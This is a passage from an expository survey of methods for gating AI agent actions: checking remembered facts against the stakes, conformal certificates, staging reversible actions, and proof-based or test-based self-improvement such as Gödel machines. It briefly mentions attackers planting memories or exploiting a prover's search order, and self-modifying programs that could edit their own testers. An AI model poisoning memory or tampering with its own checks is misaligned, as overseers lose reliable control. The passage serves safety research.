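Horvitz and Klein could trust their figures because the same random process generated all their problems. They suggest basing the prior on past queries to the prover, sorted by features such as source and size. Past queries may be a poor guide for a deployed agent, because new tasks bring new kinds of action and an agent that picks its most promising plan is subject to the optimizer's curse. An attacker who knows the search order can also put the counterexample near the end, where an unfinished search will miss it.

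In first-order logic, which can express rules about all objects of some type, the search space can keep growing while the prover works, so the share of the search completed may be undefined. Horvitz and Klein regard this as the main obstacle to extending their method, and propose estimating the size of the space from features of the problem and the progress so far. Agents that write Lean proofs face the same difficulty, because they try one idea after another and have no list of paths to count. Their designers could record how often the prover fails on claims later found to be true and on claims later found to be false, and use those rates in Bayes' rule. They would need another way to find out which claims were true, and the records may contain no examples of a rare, severe harm.

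## Agents that must verify a remembered fact before acting

A long-running assistant stores facts such as a customer's address, the location of a folder or a permission somebody granted, and it may act on them weeks later, when some will be out of date. The agent cannot prove by logic alone that a customer still lives at the stored address, so it has to look the address up. Lookups take time and sometimes give the wrong answer.

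An agent can retrieve an outdated fact even when it has also stored the current one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) stored successive versions of real facts, such as which team an athlete plays for, and then asked for the current one. Ordinary retrieval, which ranks stored sentences by their similarity to the question, put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sometimes the agent must infer a change that nobody has stated. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg months later, so an assistant planning that week's commute should not suggest cycling. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

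### When a check is worth its cost

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that whether an agent should check a remembered fact depends on the action as well as the memory. In their example, an agent may reasonably send routine printed documents to a shipping address stored 60 days ago without checking it, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable.

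In this model, an action rests on a premise that is false with probability p. The agent loses θ if it acts on a false premise, nothing if it acts on a true one, and κ if it abstains. It loses a further c if it checks the premise, and the check gives the right answer with probability r. Without a check, the agent should act if θp is less than κ. With p = 0.2 and κ = 1, it should act when θ is below 5.

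Now suppose a check with r = 0.9 is available. It confirms the premise with probability

π = (1 − p)r + p(1 − r) = 0.74

Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the premise is false after each answer:

- after a confirmation, p⁺ = p(1 − r)/π = 2.7%
- after a refutation, p⁻ = pr/(1 − π) = 69.2%

Averaged over the two answers, the chance that the premise is false is still 20%. The check therefore does nothing for an agent that will act whatever the answer, and it has value only if it can change the decision. If θ is below κ/p⁻, or about 1.4, acting is better than abstaining even after a refutation. If θ is above κ/p⁺, or 37, abstaining is better even after a confirmation. Between these limits, the agent acts on a confirmation and abstains on a refutation. Its expected loss is then c + πp⁺θ + (1 − π)κ, which comes to c + 0.02θ + 0.26. The check is worth buying when

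c < min(θp, κ) − πp⁺θ − (1 − π)κ

The right-hand side peaks at 0.64 when θ is 5, where acting and abstaining are equally good for an agent without a check. A check that costs more than 0.64 is therefore never worthwhile here. At a cost of 0.1, one check is worthwhile when θ is between 2 and 32.

The table shows expected losses when each check adds 0.1 to the loss. In the two middle columns, the agent acts only if every check confirms the premise, and it abstains as soon as one check refutes it.

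| Loss if the premise is false (θ) | Act unchecked | One check | Up to two checks | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 20.00 | 2.36 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 200.00 | 20.36 | 2.52 | 1.00 |

Requiring one confirming check before every action is too strict when little is at stake. At θ = 1, it nearly doubles the expected loss compared with acting unchecked. The same requirement is too lax when a lot is at stake. At θ = 100, acting after a confirming check loses 2.70 on average, because 2.7% of confirmed premises are still false, while abstaining would lose 1.

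### What repeated checks change

If the checks err independently, each confirmation multiplies the odds that the premise is true by r/(1 − r), which is 9 here. After n confirmations, acting is justified as long as θ is below

κ × (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (r/(1 − r))ⁿ) = 1 + 4 × 9ⁿ

The limit on θ is 37 after one confirmation, 325 after two and 2,917 after three. An agent has to plan these checks together. At θ = 100, a single check cannot change its decision, so an agent that evaluates checks one at a time abstains and loses 1, while two checks would reduce the loss to 0.72. A theorem prover that evaluates its search one step at a time makes the same mistake.

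Assuming that the checks are independent is a strong assumption, since two lookups in the same outdated address book amount to one check. If there is a 2% chance that every source repeats the same false fact, no number of confirmations can justify acting when θ is above 201.

A check that never makes mistakes is worth running at any stakes above 5, with no upper limit, provided it reduces the payoff by less than (1 − p)κ, or 0.8. A sound proof has this advantage as long as its world model is correct, so proof is most useful where errors do the most harm.

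### Experiments with checking by stakes

Wang and colleagues built this calculation into AMV-Guard, a program that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. It lists the premises behind an action, estimates the chance that each is false, and runs the check with the highest net value. If no single check is worthwhile, it looks for a pair of checks that is.

Their main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with contacts, messages and device settings. In each of 640 test cases, the agent stored facts during one session. The researchers then either changed the simulated world without telling the agent or left it unchanged, and let the agent work from memory until it proposed an action with consequences. In some cases, the checks were noisy, contradictory or unavailable. They ran the test three times with different random errors in the checks.

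| Policy | Harmful actions allowed | Mean cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act unchecked | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Run every available check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| Choose checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

The agent that checked everything still took many harmful actions, because it acted on the results without weighing the remaining risk against the possible loss. The agent with AMV-Guard completed more tasks than the agent that made no checks, partly because it made a new plan when a check failed. The harm figures exclude cases where the agent's original plan was wrong for other reasons. With those cases included, 7.0% of AMV-Guard's runs ended in harm.

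In other tests, the gate reduced the number of completed tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model, the unchecked agent completed 77.2% of tasks and the gated agent completed 70.2%. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, a simplified version of the gate cut harmful actions from 19.0% to 7.9% and completed tasks from 35.5% to 28.0%. With every check running, the agent completed only 11.0% of tasks. The AppWorld test had 100 tasks, so these figures are uncertain.

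Another experiment varied only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the memory the same. AMV-Guard checked the memory in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. At high loss, it allowed no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the stakes allowed them in 64.2% of cases. Both completed 33.6% of the high-loss cases safely, so the extra caution didn't reduce useful work. At medium loss, both versions allowed harmful actions in 64.2% of cases.

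On the development cases, planning two checks together raised the share of safe actions that the gate allowed from 17% to 100%, without allowing any harmful ones.

The method depends heavily on its estimate of p. When the researchers used the raw confidence attached to each memory, the gate ran no checks and allowed harmful actions in 65.8% of cases. After they adjusted the estimates using past cases with known outcomes, it allowed no harmful actions. In the worked example, suppose an agent believes that p is 0.02 when it is really 0.2. At θ = 6, it calculates that no single check could change its decision, so it acts and loses 1.2 on average. One check would have reduced that loss to 0.48.

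### Certification across every remaining possibility

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) instead requires a certificate before any action that affects the outside world. Its controller keeps a set of "worlds", each a possible version of the facts that matter for safety, and certifies an action only if it is safe in all of them.

Suppose an agent has to delete some temporary files and email a completion note. It remembers which folder is disposable and who should get the note. Both memories may be correct. But the folder path may now lead to shared results, in which case deleting the folder would destroy other people's work. Or the recipient's address may be outdated or planted by an attacker, in which case sending the note would be unsafe. While all three possibilities remain, the agent can do neither task.

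The controller scores how badly each possible world fits the evidence, such as the age and source of a memory and its agreement with current tool results, and drops the worlds that score above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases where the truth is known. For an error limit α of 5%, it picks a cut-off that would have kept the true world in at least 95% of those cases. The controller acts only if the action is safe in every remaining world, so an action can be unsafe only if the true world was dropped. The probability of an unsafe action is therefore at most α.

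This is a statistical certificate, meaning test evidence that a claim holds, with a stated limit on the probability of error. It is weaker than a proof, and it assumes that new cases resemble past ones and that the controller correctly judges which actions are safe in each world. If there is a probability β that the true world is missing from the list of candidates before scoring, the limit rises from α to α + β.

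### Probes that remove obstacles to a certificate

When no action qualifies, the controller looks for a probe, a low-risk way of gathering evidence. It ranks probes by how much they are likely to shrink the set of worlds that block a certificate, relative to the resources they use. In the example, checking whether the folder path is a link to another location can rule out the shared-results world, and looking up the recipient can rule out the bad address. Asking the user "are you sure?" may not rule out either. The controller can ignore facts that don't affect which actions are safe, such as the contents of unrelated files.

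Language models often choose their checks badly when left to themselves. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six inherited memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory prohibited a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. The models looked up that memory's source in about a fifth of cases, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated prohibition. When the experimenter redirected one of the two lookups to that memory, the number of decisions consistent with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The outdated memory had made the models too cautious, so a well-chosen check let them do more. In a follow-up experiment, a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that limit a possible action produced a similar improvement.

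### Staging reversible actions

SafeCommit lets an agent stage a reversible change, which means making it provisionally and inspecting the result before making it final. For example, the agent might move the folder to a holding area instead of deleting it. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, revealing a secret or overwriting data beyond recovery, require a certificate first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that stages an agent's changes, keeping them separate from the real files until the user accepts or discards them. It also keeps snapshots so that the agent can return to an earlier state.

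Agents cannot reliably draw this distinction themselves. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should complete one and decline the other. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models were no better at declining tasks that would change something than tasks that only asked for information. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

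Software outside the model can enforce the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blocks irreversible tool calls while new memory entries await validation, and lets reversible calls through. However, each tool's label is fixed, even though an action such as a refund may be reversible only for a limited time.

Reversibility labels are open to dispute. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes by how fully their effects can be undone. When one of the two researchers re-rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. Undoing an action can also cause harm. In the paper's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime.

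If probes cannot settle the matter within the budget, SafeCommit's default is for the agent to defer if new evidence is likely to arrive, escalate to a person if it lacks authority, and abstain if no acceptable action exists.

### SafeCommit's results

Akewar and Ranjan tested the controller in a simulator that included outdated, conflicting and planted memories, as well as changed permissions. Each case had three to six possible worlds and three possible actions, and probes always gave the right answer. They ran 4,000 test cases for each of ten random seeds, set α to 5%, and allowed at most two probes per case.

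| Policy | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken | Probes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Probe a random world, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Require a certificate, no probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| Require a certificate, targeted probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

Without probes, the certificate requirement lowered the share of completed tasks from 58.8% to 44.7%. It was still the better policy if an unsafe action does more than about 0.36 times as much harm as a completed task does good, with inaction counted as zero. With probes, it led to more completed tasks and fewer unsafe actions. Most of the gain in completed tasks came from probing itself, since the policy that probed a random world completed 95.2% of tasks. The certificate and better-chosen probes roughly halved the remaining unsafe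 actions.

Tightening α from 5% to 1% raised completed tasks to 99.4% and lowered unsafe actions to 0.6%, with 0.68 probes per case. The stricter standard helped here because the simulator's probes never fail, whereas real lookups sometimes do. Omitting the true world from the candidates in about 10% of cases raised unsafe actions to 10.1%, and no later probe could recover the omitted world.

### Setting the standard by stakes or by class

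A certificate with a fixed error rate α doesn't account for how bad the remaining errors are. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that choosing the action with the best worst case over a conformal prediction set is optimal for an agent that wants to guarantee a good result with probability 1 − α. An agent that maximises expected utility does better with calibrated probabilities, meaning events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time.

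Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, calculate what the difference can cost. If the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, the highest possible expected loss from an action is

worst loss inside the set + α × max(0, worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

For a certified action that loses nothing inside the set and θ outside it, this comes to αθ. With α = 5% and κ = 1, the certificate guarantees that acting is at least as good as abstaining only when θ is 20 or less. At θ = 1,000, α would have to be 0.1%, and conformal prediction needs at least 999 past cases with known answers to support that limit. At θ = 1, acting is never worse than abstaining, even on a premise known to be false. An agent that abstains at θ = 1 because it has no certificate loses 1 per decision, whereas acting unchecked would lose 0.2.

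SafeCommit's limit also applies to all cases together, including those where the agent does nothing. In the test without probes, the agent acted in 47.2% of cases and acted unsafely in 2.5% of all cases, so about 5.3% of its actions were unsafe. The risk also accumulates with repeated commitments. With 20 independent commitments, each with a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 64%.

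Checking by stakes avoids these mismatches, but it needs a usable estimate of p and a value for θ. A class-wide rule can work without either, which makes it useful for actions whose harm nobody can estimate. It still needs a complete list of possible worlds and correct labels for what can be undone. Designers can combine the two by requiring certificates for a class of actions and setting a smaller α for the more damaging ones. Akewar and Ranjan recommend something similar when they warn against applying a cut-off calibrated on reversible file edits to financial transactions.

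## Programs that rewrite themselves only on proof

An agent that edits its own program changes all its later actions, including its later edits, so one bad edit can do lasting damage. Checking an edit therefore protects more than checking a single action, such as looking up an address before sending a parcel. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful, meaning that it raises expected utility. Otherwise it keeps its current program. This condition differs from safety, because many harmless rewrites achieve nothing, and a rewrite can raise utility while harming people whom the utility function leaves out.

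### How the Gödel machine works

The machine begins with two programs that share its computing time. One, the initial policy, observes the environment and chooses actions. It can be any existing problem solver, even a poor one. The other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites that it can prove worthwhile.

The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers store in the code. Some describe the machine itself: its starting program, and how each hardware instruction changes its memory. Others state what rewards the machine can receive, what its actions cost, and what the designers know about the environment, which may be only that it follows one of a given set of probability distributions. The axioms also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, and a utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected sum of all future rewards:

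u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time step t, and T is the end of the machine's life. The policy cannot earn rewards with time that the searcher uses, so this function accounts for the rewards lost to proof search.

The searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and each tries to build a proof. A technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record what the machine's memory currently contains, but it has no instruction for writing down an invalid step. The searcher works in phases, doubling the time limits with each phase, and gives the most time to the techniques its designers consider most promising. In the tenth phase, a technique with a prior probability of 1/8 runs for up to 128 steps, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 runs for a single step.

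Schmidhuber proves that this search is at most a constant factor slower than the best technique running alone. The constant can be enormous, because it is roughly 1 divided by the technique's prior probability. If the programming language has ten equally likely instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of 10^−20, and the search may take about 10^20 times as long as the technique. The machine can speed up its searcher, but it must first prove that the change is worthwhile.

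To make a rewrite, the machine must prove a target theorem of this form:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep the current program at time t)

The theorem specifies a time t because checking a proof takes a while, and the situation may change before the machine is ready to act. Once it has a proof, the machine checks that t has not passed, waits until t, and hands control to the new program. The new program may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the utility function. The machine evaluates the change by its old utility function, so it cannot adopt an easier goal merely because it would score higher by the new standard.

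### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that whenever the machine rewrites itself, making that rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because keeping the current program includes continuing to search, so the target theorem already compares the rewrite with everything the searcher might find later.

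Suppose the machine earns 1 point per step and has 1,000 steps left. Rewrite A would raise this to 1.2 points but delete the searcher. If the searcher keeps running, it will find rewrite B after 100 steps, and B raises earnings to 2 points per step. Adopting A yields 1,200 points and waiting for B yields 100 + 1,800 = 1,900, so the target theorem for A is false. If A instead kept the searcher, adopting it would yield 120 + 1,800 = 1,920 points, and the machine should take A now and B later.

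The theorem applies to any utility function that designers can write formally, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. Good results in practice also require the axioms to be true, since consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware or the environment. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Proofs about a successor that will itself act on proofs raise a further difficulty, connected with Löb's theorem.

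If the searcher never finds a rewrite it can prove is better, the machine does worse than its initial policy would have done alone. For example, if the policy alone would earn 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, and the machine gives half its time to the searcher, it earns half a point per step. A rewrite that ends the search and earns 2 points per step would bring the total above 1,000 only if the machine found it within about 667 steps. Reducing the searcher's share of the time is also a rewrite, so that requires a proof too.

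### Improvements that nobody can prove

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove to be one. Some cannot be proved from its axioms, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and others have proofs too long for it to find in its lifetime. He also describes a looser version of the target theorem that replaces "higher" with "at least as high". This version allows rewrites that bring no improvement, but the machine must still prove that they do no harm.

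His reply is that people could not do much with such improvements either. This is reasonable as a claim about proof, since a person working from the same axioms faces the same limits. But people often adopt an improvement because it worked in a trial. Suppose an old program solves 50 of 100 test tasks and a new version solves 60 of another 100. Most engineers would install the new version without proof that it is better. If every success rate was equally likely before the tests, there is about an 8% chance that the new version is worse.

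Schmidhuber answers part of this objection well. The machine's axioms include probability theory, and it can record test results as facts. From the same starting assumption, it could prove that the new version's expected success rate is 59.8%, against 50.0% for the old one. It would need to prove only that the new version is better in expectation. It also doesn't always need exact utilities. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can double the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher, which is clearly worth the moment it takes to make the change. In another, an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. can show that it should leave for a shop that closes at 8.30, without first working out the best route.

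But the target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, while the engineer's comparison concerns success on similar tasks. The machine must also prove that the new version won't reduce later rewards, for instance by impairing its search for further rewrites, and its axioms must be rich enough to settle the question. People install the new version without settling it, and sometimes regret it. So the reply fails for improvements that a trial supports but the axioms don't cover. Schmidhuber's own earlier work provides examples. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues built learners that changed themselves without proof and undid any change that had not been followed by faster reward. These learners solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe.

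*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey Schmidhuber co-wrote, treats the Gödel machine as the theoretical upper limit of self-improvement. It lists a 2012 attempt by Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber to build one, but the modern systems it covers rely on experience and test results. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove that no general procedure can decide whether a program's change to itself is an improvement. They also find that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical approximations.

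### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement and tested each change instead. They argue that for most changes to an AI system, proving a benefit is impossible in practice. A new testing tool, for example, may confuse a coding agent instead of helping it if the tool was designed for a different setup.

The system consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and the Python code around it, which the agent can edit. That code contains the agent's tools, instructions and working procedure. Each round has four steps:

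1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the records of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because they may lead to better ones. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score s and falls with the number n of working children it already has. It is proportional to

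1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent.

Tests are expensive, so each new agent first attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt another 50. On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source Python software, the most promising agents go on to 200 tasks in total. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the SWE-bench score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

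Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Initial agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
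| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

None of these alternatives required proof, so the 30-percentage-point rise on SWE-bench does not measure how much requiring proof reduces an agent's performance. An agent that found no proofs would have stayed at 20.0%, but nobody has tested how many useful changes a proof searcher could have justified, or how much testing it would have saved.

The experiment does show why testing works well here. Only 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, so nearly half of the rewrites broke something essential. A harm rate that high would usually favour the strict proof rule in the inequality from the opening example, but the inequality also depends on the size of the loss. Here a failed rewrite wasted only the computing time for one attempt, because the new agents ran in an isolated environment and the archive still held every working version. The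 same code changes would be far more dangerous in an agent that was controlling a power station while it rewrote itself.

The best agent in the SWE-bench run also had ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepts only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage. A Gödel machine could in principle accept such a step, because its utility function covers the whole future, but it would first have to prove that later gains would outweigh the loss.

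Much of the improvement carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the initial agent solved 19.0% with the same model. They caution that changes aimed only at a benchmark can introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour, and they consider higher scores necessary but not sufficient evidence of progress.

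### Its successors in 2026

Later systems have mostly improved the search. An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, judges an agent by the results of its whole line of descent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang's team prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. The actual system estimates that value from tests, so the theorem does not make its rewrites any more certain.

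*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent better evidence about what to change. Earlier systems usually showed it a record of one failed task. The Mendel machine can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents from separate lines of descent on the same task. With 200 task evaluations, it raised an agent's score from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks. The Huxley machine reached 73.3% and 77.9% with the same number of evaluations.

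The Huxley agent that had improved on Polyglot scored 13.3% on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, below the initial agent's 16.7%. The Mendel agent scored 26.7%. Both had made large gains on the tasks used for selection, but only the Mendel agent kept a clear advantage on the harder benchmark. Liu and colleagues point out that better evidence doesn't guarantee a correct edit, and that they could do only a few independent runs.

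Other successors let the system change more of itself. In the Darwin machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agents can edit that procedure too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score, so agents can improve at tasks such as writing papers, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. The evaluation standard may change only between stages of the search. An agent that improves by one stage's standard may be worse by the next stage's, so a series of accepted changes no longer guarantees progress towards one goal.

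### Certificates in place of proofs

In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), Wu, Yin and colleagues developed a method that demands less than proof but more than ordinary testing, and revised it substantially in 2026. A program may replace itself only if it has a statistical certificate that the replacement is better. The method also limits the probability that the program will ever accept a change that brings no improvement.

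Let U(s) be the average score of program s on tasks drawn from a fixed distribution. A replacement c is an improvement if U(c) > U(s). Accepting any other replacement is an error. Before each test, the system freezes both programs and sets the largest acceptable chance of error, α. It then runs both on fresh tasks and records the difference X between their scores, which lies between −1 and 1.

One way to build a certificate is to treat the evidence as a series of bets. The system starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each task, where λ is the fraction it stakes. If the replacement is no better, the money cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check the total after every task and accept the replacement if the total reaches 1/α. With λ = 0.2, each win multiplies the money by 1.2 and each loss by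 0.8. For α = 5%, the money has to reach 20, which takes at least 17 wins.

The risk of error accumulates over repeated tests, as it does over SafeCommit's repeated commitments, so Wu and colleagues set a lifetime error budget δ and divide it among the tests. One possible division gives the k-th test

α(k) = δ/(k(k + 1))

However many tests there are, these limits never add up to more than δ. If δ is 5%, the limit is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. A failed test also uses up its share of δ.

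Their main theorem states that the probability of ever accepting a non-improvement is then at most δ. The proof adds up the chances of error in the individual tests, so the tests don't have to be independent. The theorem requires each test's chance of error to stay within its limit whatever happened before, and the system must set that limit before it sees the new evidence. If the scoring standard also stays fixed and the system makes only certified changes, its average score never falls, with probability at least 1 − δ.

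A Gödel machine's proof covers the rest of its life, whereas this certificate covers only the average score on the chosen tasks. It doesn't limit rare disasters or guarantee that the system will find any improvements. Wu and colleagues also accept that the program must not be able to edit the tester, the test data or the record of the error budget, though Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite everything.

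### What certificates cost in the experiments

In the main numerical test, the program estimated areas under curves by dividing each curve into intervals. It started with 16 intervals, and each proposed change would move it to a different setting between 8 and 64. Its utility was the share of 36 problems it solved to within 0.001. Each policy was run 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run. Light screening compared the old and new settings on eight randomly drawn problems, and the stricter policies followed a promising result with a longer test.

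| Policy | Runs with an error | Final utility | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| Light screening only | 76.50% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% limit per test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a 5% lifetime budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Rejecting every change was by far the worst policy, and a strict proof rule does exactly that when the prover finds no proof. Screening alone achieved 94% of the gain that certificates did. Certificates with a lifetime budget added 1.84 percentage points but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening.

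Whether those extra points justify the extra testing depends on how much the program will be used. If solving a problem is worth 100 evaluations, the gain makes up for the extra 2,528 evaluations after about 1,400 problems. If it is worth only one evaluation, that takes about 137,000 problems. When Wu and colleagues required accuracy to within 0.0001, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final utility as certificates (60.96%), so the additional testing brought no benefit.

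Every run that went wrong under screening included at least one change that lowered the score, but the average final score was less than two points lower. The errors did little lasting damage because the program could return to a better setting in a later round.

The lifetime budget did worse in four simulated settings where the replacements included good, useless and harmful changes. The largest available gain was 0.25 in two of them and 0.10 in the other two. In one setting of each pair, large gains were also more likely after earlier successes.

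| Largest gain | Earlier successes help | Final utility, 5% per test | Final utility, lifetime budget | Runs with an error, 5% per test | Runs with an error, lifetime budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 1.303 | 1.254 | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| 0.25 | Yes | 1.848 | 1.768 | 3.35% | 0.20% |
| 0.10 | No | 0.121 | 0.031 | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| 0.10 | Yes | 0.126 | 0.031 | 3.90% | 0.15% |

The stricter budget lowered final utility by about 4% when large gains were available and by about 75% when they were not. It also required more evaluations in all four settings. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect. With a 5% limit per test, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. The system gave up useful improvements mainly to avoid harmless mistakes, because it counts changes with no effect as errors, just as it does harmful ones.

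If a program instead accepts changes that may each lower its score by up to one point, 20 changes can lower it by as much as 20 points. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this gradual decline, which they call bio-creep, in medical software that receives repeated updates.

### Why later improvements are harder to certify

The power of a test is its chance of accepting a real improvement. For a gain of 0.10 in the simulated settings, where the new program wins 55% of comparisons, Wu and colleagues calculate a power of 28.7% at a 5% error limit. At the tenth test under the lifetime budget, the power is 4.6%.

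The limit for the tenth test is 0.05/110, so the imaginary money has to reach 2,200 instead of 20. Each test stops after 512 comparisons. To pass at that point, the new program needs at least 290 wins under the 5% limit and at least 301 at the tenth test. It wins about 282 on average, so it needs some luck to pass under the 5% limit and much more at the tenth test.

The betting method accounts for part of the low power, because with a stake of 0.2 the money hardly grows when the gain is only 0.10. But even the best possible test with the same limits would have a power of 14.6% at the tenth test, compared with 73.3% at a 5% limit. A better method could therefore recover some of the lost power, but to recover most of it the system would also have to gather more evidence.

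Fortunately, the amount of evidence needed grows slowly. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simpler test that fixes its sample size in advance. For a gain of μ and a chance β of missing it, a sufficient number of comparisons is

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Detecting a gain of 0.10 with 80% probability requires about 1,800 comparisons at a 5% limit. Under the lifetime budget, the tenth test requires about 3,270 and the thousandth about 5,770. The size of the gain matters far more, because halving it quadruples the required sample.

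By the same formula, roughly 200 comparisons would be enough to certify the Darwin machine's whole rise of 30 percentage points on SWE-bench at a 5% limit. Certifying a single 3-point improvement would take about 20,000, but the Darwin machine tested each agent on at most 200 tasks. Other tests can require fewer comparisons, but many small improvements would still take more effort to certify than they are worth.

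Certificates are more practical when a new version takes much longer to produce than to test. Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier that twice produced a candidate replacement for itself. In comparisons where only one version was right, the first candidate won 3,941 and lost 954, so the system accepted it. Its accuracy on separate images was 77.35%, up from 65.36%. The second candidate scored 0.43 points higher than its parent during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system rejected it. On the separate images it was only 0.04 points better than its parent. Training took about four hours, while the comparisons for both certificates took about a minute.

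### When self-improvement must eventually stop

Under some conditions, a system with a lifetime error budget will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever and good replacements never run out. Wu and colleagues prove this for systems that meet three conditions:

- The error limits of all the tests add up to a finite budget δ.
- For every replacement, including good ones, the test would accept with probability at most α(k) if the evidence came from a comparison with no real difference.
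- There is a fixed number C such that no possible set of evidence is ever more than C times as likely as it would be without a real difference.

Under these conditions, even an excellent replacement has at most a C × α(k) chance of passing the k-th test, so the expected number of accepted changes over all tests is at most C × δ. Suppose each test uses ten comparisons and no replacement gains more than 0.10. Then C is 1.1^10, or about 2.6. With a budget δ of 5%, the system accepts at most 0.13 changes on average, even if it runs forever, so it will probably never change at all.

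With 512 comparisons and no limit on the size of the gains, C is 2^512. The theorem still holds, but the bound is too large to help predict when a real system would stop. A system can also avoid the third condition by collecting more evidence for later tests, as the formula for sample size suggests. Resetting the error budget would also let the system keep accepting changes, but the lifetime guarantee would no longer hold.

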